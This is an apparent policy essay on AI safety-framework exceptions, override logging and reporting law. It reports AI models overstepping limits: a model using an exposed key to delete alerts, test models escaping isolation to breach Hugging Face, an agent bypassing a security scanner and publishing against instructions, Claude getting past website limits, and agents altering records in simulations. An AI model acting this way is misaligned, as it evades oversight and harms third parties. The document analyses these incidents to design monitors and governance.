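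Some repeats are necessary because tests can be faulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model that writes software, describes a simulated break-in where the model was supposed to avoid setting off alerts. It set off too many, found a key that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the alerts and finish the task. OpenAI removed the key, and the model then failed. The new result suited the company, because a model that can't complete such break-ins looks less dangerous. But the fault was real, and OpenAI published both results. It also treated the model as dangerous based on other evidence, so the repeat didn't affect that decision.

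### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's release of the same model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026 led to a dispute about what a safety check required. It was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had reached the High level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, so it treated the model as High.

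The framework called for safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) when the company used models at that level widely in-house. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply. The dispute was partly legal because California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

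OpenAI argued that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

OpenAI's version of the rule has a reasonable argument behind it. To escape or secretly sabotage research, a model would probably need to follow a plan over a long period as well as know how to break into computers. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

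The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a security firm, tested the model on realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none. But OpenAI's simulated break-ins suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and an American government centre testing the model saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes.

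OpenAI applied a different burden of proof to each half of its rule. It assumed the model had dangerous cyber skills because it could not rule them out, but assumed the model did not have enough autonomy to matter, even though it could not reliably measure that either. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the disputed safeguards. The company monitored most internal use of its coding models, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. So the choice of what to assume about autonomy probably determined whether the model could go ahead on schedule.

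Nolan reported that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, it published its interpretation in the same document that announced the launch. A company that interprets a rule when the strict reading would cause a delay will struggle to convince outsiders that it would have read the rule the same way a year earlier.

### The Hugging Face breach

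In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models were supposed to work on isolated computers, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company had never planned to release.

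OpenAI had deliberately given the models fewer safeguards than its public products have. This was a sensible exception, because a test can't measure a model's ability to carry out attacks if the model refuses to try. But the company had not added enough other protections to compensate. It monitored the reasoning of many models in training but did not run those monitors on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, since the company had studied the incident by then and knew what to look for.

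The tests also continued after warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen a model get onto the internet without permission and exchange messages with other models through a shared software service. In early July, the models' activity made that service fail. The staff who handled the failure closed one route, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but the leaders in charge did not know how significant the other team's findings were. The models were back on the internet the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

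Restarting work after a fault should count as a new decision, with its own approver. That approver needs to know about earlier incidents involving the same model or system, just as someone approving an exception needs to see earlier refusals. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also published a technical report on the incident, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the models' behaviour.

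### Did the models reach "Critical"?

The highest level in OpenAI's framework, Critical, is for models with much more dangerous abilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without help, as Astra later did. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

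In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, Nolan (2026) reported that several experts thought the July models had qualified. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project pointed out that the models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Nobody had given them Hugging Face as a target.

Johnston also gave a reason for doubt. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The framework's definition is also about what a single model can do, but these models had pooled their work across separate tests. OpenAI thinks this took them well beyond what any one of them could have done alone.

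OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. In August, it confirmed that it had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI described as comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI quarantined that model's weights, but its account of the incident doesn't include a rating for it.

OpenAI halted only part of its work after the breach and the first signs that Astra might be Critical. On 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, while others that already met the new standard continued. This may well have been better than stopping everything, because the company needed to run the model to test its safeguards. But a reader of the framework would have expected development to stop.

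The AI Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises the condition for ending a halt as circular. Read literally, the condition lets OpenAI resume once it has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if it hasn't built them, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. In August the company went further and made staff meet the new security standard before they resumed, but the wording would still let a less careful management resume after writing a document. A better condition would name the tests that the safeguards must pass and someone outside the research team to confirm the results.

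Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that its model lacked long-range autonomy. These models had reportedly worked independently for days, so on OpenAI's own reading of its framework, the disputed safeguards should now have applied.

### Revising the frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks in ways that could let them proceed where an earlier version would have stopped them. A revision lasts longer than an override and applies to every later model.

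When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it added a clause that allows it to change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, but they still prevent some, because criminals may not know about the rival's model or may find it harder to use. The clause could also lower standards across the industry. If every developer promises only to be safer than the least careful one, a single reckless release loosens the requirements for all of them.

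AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covered misalignment during in-house use. But it concluded that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute ten months later was about that same part of the framework.

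The 2025 version also dropped the Low and Medium risk levels and kept only High and Critical. The two lower levels had not stopped any release, and removing them simplified the document. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes them as useful for tracking how quickly models were becoming more dangerous. A company that reports only High and Critical gives less warning that a model is approaching a limit.

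OpenAI keeps practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework, separate from the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties. This could make promises made only in the Preparedness Framework harder to enforce in court. It could also encourage the company to promise more than the law requires, if doing so no longer exposes it to fines.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its requirement for stronger protection against theft of models above a certain level of danger. The revised requirement excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that hold a model's weights. About a week later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Defending against a skilled employee is very hard, and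 the company may have been right to admit that it could not yet do so. It could have admitted this by making an exception with an end date, which would have kept the original goal in force.

The February 2026 rewrite went further by dropping Anthropic's original commitment to pause on its own if its protections fell behind. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training would not have helped anyone while competitors went ahead. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Both could be right, since a lone pause may achieve little and a company without fixed limits may not notice how much risk it has come to accept.

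Axios reported that OpenAI had already made some safeguards stricter when it began its latest rewrite in 2026. The revision still deserves close attention because OpenAI was working on it while Astra might be Critical and a large training run was on hold.

### Making exceptions end

An expiry date does little if people can extend it with one click, so renewing an exception should require a new request. The requester should report what people did under the exception, whether the substitute safeguards worked and why the check is still unfinished. "Circumstances have not changed" is a weak reason to renew, because the original request described those circumstances as temporary.

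In the invented Heron case, three security teams have access to an untested model until Sunday at 18:00, but the missing tests aren't due to finish until Wednesday. If the teams have repaired four of the seven remaining versions by Sunday and the session logs show no misuse, the approver could reasonably extend access until Wednesday. If they have repaired none, the model isn't helping much and the approver should let access end.

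An exception should not last longer than the check it replaces would have taken. Heron's tests needed a week, so by the following Wednesday the company should have the results and no longer need an exception. If the tests are late because the product team took the testers for other work, that team should not benefit from the delay. Someone more senior than the original approver should therefore decide on a second renewal, and nobody should be able to grant a third.

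Teams can avoid a limit on renewals by presenting a renewal as a new exception. A product group might get a one-week exception for Heron 2.1, another for Heron 2.2 and a third for Heron 2.3, all for the same unfinished test. The company should count exceptions by check and by product as well as by request. If teams get three exceptions to the same check in three months, whoever maintains it should have to find out whether it is too slow, too strict or starting too late. The right threshold will vary between companies, but management should set it before any team is close to reaching it.

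The same approach helps with weaknesses a company decides to tolerate at launch. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, outside testers found six methods that consistently got past one of its main cyber safeguards. OpenAI judged them "not blocking" because it had other layers of protection, and committed to fixing them. The public system card gives no date for the fixes. A known weakness without a repair date can easily become permanent, so the approval should lapse if the weakness is still there after, say, 60 days.

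### Changing a check that is blocking something

Nobody should loosen a check while it is blocking a decision. The people involved know which model will benefit, and they will find arguments for the change more convincing than they would if no decision were pending. Some changes still can't wait, so the company needs to decide in advance how it will treat each kind of change.

| Change made while a model is waiting | How it affects that model |
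|---|---|
| A stricter pass mark or an extra test | It applies at once |
| Repair of a faulty test | It applies once someone outside the team has confirmed the fault; both results stay on record |
| A looser pass mark | It applies only to later models |
| A new method of measuring the danger | It applies only to later models, after both methods have run side by side |
| An interpretation of unclear wording | The stricter reading applies until the company revises the text |

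JPMorgan would have had to keep its old risk model for the traders who were over the limit. It could have run the new model beside the old one for a few months, as was normal at the bank, and seen that the new model halved the risk figure, so the limit needed to fall as well. An AI developer can make the same comparison more quickly by running a new test on models it has already judged. If five of ten earlier models failed the old test and only two fail the new one, the company should find out why before relying on the new test.

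A company could avoid this rule by loosening the check the week before a model reaches it. A rule that began on the day of the final evaluation would not have covered Anthropic's May 2025 revision. A company should therefore fix the rules for a model on the day its main training run starts, before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be. Under this approach, OpenAI could apply any stricter parts of its new framework to Astra immediately, but should judge that model by the old version wherever the new one is looser.

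Keeping the old rules will sometimes delay a harmless model because of a test that everyone agrees is bad. The company can then use its exception process, with a named approver, substitute safeguards and an end date, and fix the test for the next model. This takes more effort than changing the pass mark, but the record will show that the model failed the test and someone decided to release it anyway.

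## Overrides when AI agents do the work

Safety checks increasingly apply to work done by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents work faster than people and encounter more checks. When a check blocks an action, some agents look for another way to do it.

Suppose an agent acts once every ten seconds, and one action in 100 runs into a check. In eight hours it takes 2,880 actions and runs into about 29 checks. Fifty such agents run into about 1,440 in the same period, which is too many for one person to consider properly.

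An AI agent's persistence is a bigger problem than its speed. To use invented figures, suppose each attempt to get round a restriction has a 0.5 per cent chance of working, independent of the others. An engineer who tries up to five times has about a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding, while an agent that tries up to 200 times has about a 63 per cent chance. A restriction that has stopped busy employees for years may therefore fail on an agent's first afternoon. A developer should count blocked attempts and stop the agent after two or three.

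### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. It had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not covered.

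In one case, OpenAI staff told a model to share its results only inside the company. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish results, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, then published. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but it could not take the information back because other participants had already seen it. Several later record entries cited the submission.

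In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. Disclosing a bypass is useful to an investigator, but it does not make the bypass authorised.

OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. They also built a monitor that examines a whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. Users could also see more clearly what the model had done.

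Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model would have shut down every process it had permission to stop if the command had not timed out, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

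The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI published no catch rate, and it had designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. The model also doesn't always act the same way, so a replay without incident may mean only that it did something else. OpenAI further tested the safeguards in real use by restoring limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

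The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that the company has since tuned them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. That is sensible if staff test each adjustment against the old failures. Otherwise, small changes that no one treats as exceptions could gradually weaken the monitor.

### The user who can dismiss the stop

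When OpenAI's monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to get around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false, so the decision rests with the person whose work the pause delays.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. Real misbehaviour is probably rare, so most pauses may well be false alarms, as with the hospital software that flags suspicious access. The user also knows the task. If an agent starts deleting 3,000 files, a security officer may mistake a clean-up the user requested that morning for sabotage. If every false alarm meant waiting an hour for a stranger, some staff would move their agents to a system without the monitor.

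The user wants the result, perhaps after waiting two days for it, and the agent may be close to finishing. That user can easily accept an explanation for an override because it sounds plausible, even if it isn't a good one, and the agent may have written it. The user may also understand the task but not security. A mathematician who can judge whether a proof is sound may not recognise an attempt to get into a colleague's files.

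The harm can also affect people other than the user. A user can accept a risk to their own files, but has no right to accept one for another company whose server the agent is probing.

OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often users dismiss a pause or how often they are right to do so. Like any high override rate, a high dismissal rate would be hard to interpret until someone other than those users had read a sample of the cases.

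OpenAI sends some alerts to its safety and security teams instead. Fortune (2026) reported that the model pauses automatically if those teams can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. The teams are more independent than the user, but the model can keep running while they investigate, whereas the session monitor can pause it first. For a grave alert, a developer should pause the model immediately and allow only safety staff to lift the pause.

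Anthropic leaves less to discretion. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that flags suspicious actions, in this case attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human.

| Who can dismiss the stop | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Minutes | The person who wants the result judges the alarm |
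| The user, with later review of a sample | Minutes | Review may miss a single disastrous dismissal, or come too late |
| The user for minor alerts, a second person for grave ones | Minutes, or longer for a grave alert | The system may put a grave alert in the minor group |
| Safety staff for every alert | A wait for the person on call | Staff know less about the task and may fall behind |
| Nobody, because the task ends | Possibly hours of lost work | The user may simply start the task again |

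Random sampling is better at catching repeated bad dismissals than isolated ones. If reviewers read one dismissal in ten at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one of ten bad dismissals by the same user, but only a 10 per cent chance of seeing a bad dismissal that happens once.

The third arrangement, combined with sampling of the minor dismissals, is therefore the best for ordinary internal use. The company should define grave alerts in advance so that the user can't decide which alerts count as grave. The definition should at least cover an agent that reaches outside the company's systems, uses a credential nobody gave it, or interferes with monitoring, logs or another model's training. The session stays paused until the second person answers. If an alert ends the task, restarting it should need the same approval as lifting a pause.

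### Other people's websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing restricted data, and bypassing limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier that year.

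Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports another case, in which Claude got past a fee for total vote counts from Georgia. It did not open or change any voter registration records.

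The fee was a minor matter, but the check belonged to someone else, so neither the agent, its user, nor Anthropic's chief executive could waive it. A developer's override process covers only the developer's own checks. If a monitor pauses an agent at another organisation's barrier, only someone at that organisation can properly let it through.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. The ban will last until the company is confident it can control its agents, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic had also concluded that its alignment training was not yet enough for skills such as search and computer use.

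Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has made a similar change. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It was standard, and AISI had deliberately switched it on, when Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of one test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

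Removing the connection to the live web blocks access regardless of what the agent or an impatient user decides. But customers' agents do use the live web, and an agent that behaves well on an imitation of it may behave differently on the real one. Anthropic now has fewer chances to find this out before release. The ban also covers only evaluations, although some of the disclosed actions happened in internal use.

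"Confident" is a loose condition for ending the ban. Like OpenAI's condition for ending a halt, it needs named tests and an outside decision-maker. Anthropic could then restore access to a few websites whose owners have agreed to take part.

### Microsoft's rule that an agent should fail

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026, with the guiding idea that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027.

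An agent that can't finish a task without getting past a scanner should return the unfinished task and an explanation. This would have been the right rule for OpenAI's long-running model. Badly set rules will make agents fail at harmless work, but a person can then fix the rule or request an override, and the company will usually have lost only time.

A model has to learn that failing is acceptable. If its training rewards only finished tasks, it will be rewarded thousands of times for getting past obstacles, which will work against a sentence in a code of conduct that says it may fail. Developers therefore need to reward an agent for stopping at a real barrier and check that it hasn't learned to give up whenever a task is hard.

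Rules for AI agents also have to specify which instruction takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI's model had conflicting instructions from its user and the benchmark, so it was arguably following one of them when it published. To be usable, Microsoft's rule would have to require the model to follow the stricter instruction until a person settles the conflict.

An AI agent that recognises a danger may still not stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during cyber tests. Testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went on attacking. A trained rule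 like Microsoft's therefore also needs an outside barrier.

In some of the four incidents, though, Claude tried to stop the task. Every agent should have a reliable way to do that, such as a command that ends the work and sends a report. An agent that tries to stop but gets an automatic instruction to continue is under pressure to do the wrong thing.

### What an agent may and may not do

An agent may report that a check has blocked it. The report should state which check it was, what the agent was trying to do and what remains unfinished. It should go to the user and, if the alert is serious, to safety staff as well. The agent may collect facts for an override request, but a person has to decide whether to make one, and the test results should come directly from the testing system.

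An AI agent's duty to report concerns also needs an end point. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test before its launch. A fictional version of the chief executive reviewed Claude's warning and rejected it. Claude kept raising the alarm, helped an employee challenge what looked like a cover-up and coached them on whistleblowing. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour".

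A chief executive acting alone should not be able to bury a failed test, so some readers will sympathise with Claude. But an agent can misread the evidence, and thousands of copies may misread it the same way. A better remedy is to send the agent's first report to someone the chief executive doesn't control, such as the board's safety committee. The agent has then done its part, and people can decide whether to take the matter further.

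An agent may not approve an override for itself or for another agent. If one agent requests an override and another approves it, the log will show two names, but no person will have weighed the risk.

**Credentials.** An agent must not hold the passwords or keys that make an override work. This is hard to enforce because agents often run under their user's account and can do whatever the user can. Each agent therefore needs its own account with fewer permissions. Lifting a stop should require something outside the agent's reach, such as a physical key that the user has to touch. Instructions alone are not enough, since GPT-5.3-Codex used a key that testers had left exposed by mistake.

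**Review.** An agent may not review its own case, and neither may another copy of the same model. In simulations described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic found that agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The behaviour included protecting another model and trying to influence an evaluation. Simulations don't show how often this happens in real work, but a company shouldn't let its safety record depend on how often it does.

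Whenever a person dismisses an automatic stop, the system should log an override, even if that person is sure the alarm was false, because a reviewer needs to check that judgment. The entry should include the alert, the part of the session that triggered it, the user's one-line reason, and the time between the pause and the dismissal. Most of these overrides will be proper, so the label "override" should not imply that the user did something wrong.

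### Whether reviewers could keep up

One objection is that agents will produce more alerts than anyone can read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins like the four above, and a first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken one person more than 400 years of full-time work. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

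But an alert leads to a dismissal only when a person looks at the paused session and decides to continue, which limits the number of dismissals. Suppose staff run 2,000 agent sessions a day, the monitor pauses 2 per cent of them, and users dismiss 36 of the 40 pauses. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each dismissal needs six hours to read them all. At a company ten times the size, the same reviewer could read one in ten, and would not need to read the serious alerts because a second person has already examined them.

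Users could still generate a large number of overrides by dismissing pauses without looking. Reviewers could find these cases in the log and start with them, since a user who clears a six-hour session in four seconds hasn't read it. If the total keeps growing anyway, the monitor is probably raising too many false alarms and its owners should fix it. Dropping the log would remove the evidence they need to fix it.

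Software can group similar cases and put the worrying ones at the top, but it shouldn't close a case by itself. An earlier Anthropic scan, which used an AI agent to search, missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The company noticed the gap only while collecting transcripts for METR. People should therefore also read a random sample of the cases the software ranks as harmless.

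Having a second person for grave alerts is the larger expense, because someone must be available at night and at weekends. If one pause in 20 is grave, the smaller company has two grave pauses a day and the larger one has 20. Both are manageable with a proper rota. Developers can also find people when they take a risk seriously. Anthropic told Fortune that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

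## Reporting overrides to boards, regulators and the public

A board can't object to an override it doesn't know about, as happened with OpenAI's directors when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. Regulators and the public depend even more on what a company chooses to tell them, because as of December 2026 the law rarely requires companies to disclose overrides.

### What directors need to see

A yearly count of exceptions is not enough. A count of twelve could describe a company that allowed twelve unrelated one-day exceptions or one that waived the same bioweapons test every month. The count also arrives too late for directors to stop any of them.

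The board's safety committee should receive the full request for each exception to proceed within a day of its approval, including the failed test results and the risk officer's doubts. At a dozen exceptions a year and 20 minutes each, a director would spend four hours a year reading them. The committee also needs a monthly list of:

- every open exception, with its expiry date and the number of renewals
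- every late test, with its result or the number of days it is overdue
- every refused request, with the approver's reason
- every bypass that staff have found
- every change to a check, with the models that were waiting to pass it.

Overdue tests matter because the company made each exception on the promise that it would finish the test later. If five of twelve tests are overdue, the company has in effect dropped those five. The number of refusals shows whether approvers ever turn requests down. A year without refusals may mean that staff made only strong requests, and directors can check by reading a few of the approved ones. Minor soft blocks and dismissed agent alerts may run to thousands, so the committee needs only their rates and the individual serious cases.

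The risk officer should send these papers directly to the board, because a chief executive who wanted the exception may leave out unfavourable details. The EU's code of practice for AI models describes a suitable structure, in which a board committee oversees risk management, an executive who doesn't run research or products monitors it, and someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the system works.

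Directors also have to respond to what they read. JPMorgan's regulator received reports of the bank's limit breaches and did nothing with them. The committee's minutes should therefore record what the directors asked about each exception and the answers they received.

### California: a duty to follow the published framework

Three American states and the EU have rules on how the largest AI developers manage severe risks. None of these rules requires a developer to report an override as such.

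The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Whether an override breaks SB 53 depends on what the company wrote in its framework. Suppose one company promises to finish all safeguard tests before release, and another promises the same unless its chief safety officer approves an exception. If both release similar models a week before the tests are finished, the second with that approval, only the first has broken the law. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, whose group accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, complained in Nolan's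 report about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A developer that wants room for exceptions should at least publish who can grant them and on what conditions, so that outsiders can check whether it followed its own procedure.

Even the first company doesn't have to tell the state that it broke its framework. It only has to avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A reader could compare these summaries with the framework and notice a missing test.

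Exceptions for internal deployment are harder to spot. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If an exception lets staff use a model before anyone has assessed it, there may be no assessment to summarise.

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to publish anything when it sets a rule aside for one model under an exception clause. A company could therefore avoid publication by granting the same exception repeatedly instead of changing the rule.

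Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage
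- death or injury caused by a loss of control, or by tampering with a model's weights or stealing them
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

An override that leads to a near miss usually falls outside this definition. Even when an incident qualifies, the state's reporting form has to cover only the date, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. California could learn much more by adding a question about whether anyone overrode a safety check.

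### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act closely follows California's law, including the duty to comply with a published framework, and has the same gap on overrides.

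New York's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company may have to report before its investigation is finished. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The act also creates an office that can write regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements to improve safety and transparency. New York could probably use this power to make developers report their exceptions without passing another law.

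Wilson Sonsini explains that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in two stages. Most of it, including a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, applies from 1 January 2027. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins a year later, although the largest developers will already have frameworks because of the other two states' laws.

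From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state had required this. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation from the act's framework rules. Those rules require the company to follow its own framework, so an override that materially breaks it should appear in the audit. An override that the framework permits is not a deviation, but it may still come up because the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail.

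The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Since audits are annual, the public could learn about an override more than a year after it happened. Disclosure would then come too late to affect the release, but it could still influence how the company handles the next one.

### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July and postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category from the underlying models that the chapter covers.

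Companies that sign the code agree to develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what they don't know. The code has no exception for emergencies, so a company that skips a test must still be able to justify its conclusion about the risks, which is harder without the result.

By the time it releases the model, the company must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what could undermine that conclusion and how the company decided to proceed. An honest account of that decision would mention any exception the company made. If the company replaced one of the security measures listed in the code, it must also explain how the substitute serves the same purpose. These rules come closest to requiring an override report, but a company could still describe an exception as an ordinary approval.

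The code lets a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding, but the company can leave the detailed test results for the full report.

A company must record overrides that break its own framework in a separate assessment, which it must carry out at least once a year after releasing a model. The assessment must list "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". This is a good internal record, but the rule on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates, not the assessment.

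The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

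### One exception, four sets of deadlines

Suppose that on Wednesday 3 March 2027 (day 0), a large developer approves an exception and releases a new model, Kite, to business customers in America and Europe before finishing one of its cyber safeguard tests. The company's framework allows such exceptions.

On Tuesday 9 March (day 6), Kite fails the test. Staff withdraw the model but overlook one customer's connection. On Friday 12 March (day 9), Kite goes beyond a task it was given through that connection, breaks into a hospital's network and changes a prescription. A patient is seriously hurt, and the developer finds out the same day.

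| Who must hear | Exception, day 0 | Failed test, day 6 | Incident, day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's safety committee (recommended here, not required by these laws) | Day 1 | Day 6 | Day 9 |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No duty | No duty | Day 24 |
| New York's new AI office | No duty | No duty | Day 12 |
| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | No duty | No duty | Day 12 |
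| The EU's AI Office | Reasons for proceeding on day 0; full report by day 21 if it accepts a delay | An updated report within a "reasonable" time, sent within five business days of being finalised | Day 14 |
| The police or another suitable authority, under the three state laws | No duty | No duty | Day 10, if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| The public | Summaries of the risk assessments, under California and New York law | No duty | No duty |

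The company must report to the states because it lost control of a model and somebody was injured. If the hospital had noticed the altered prescription in time and nobody had been hurt, the three state deadlines would probably not apply. The EU's five-day deadline would still apply, because a serious break-in is reportable in itself.

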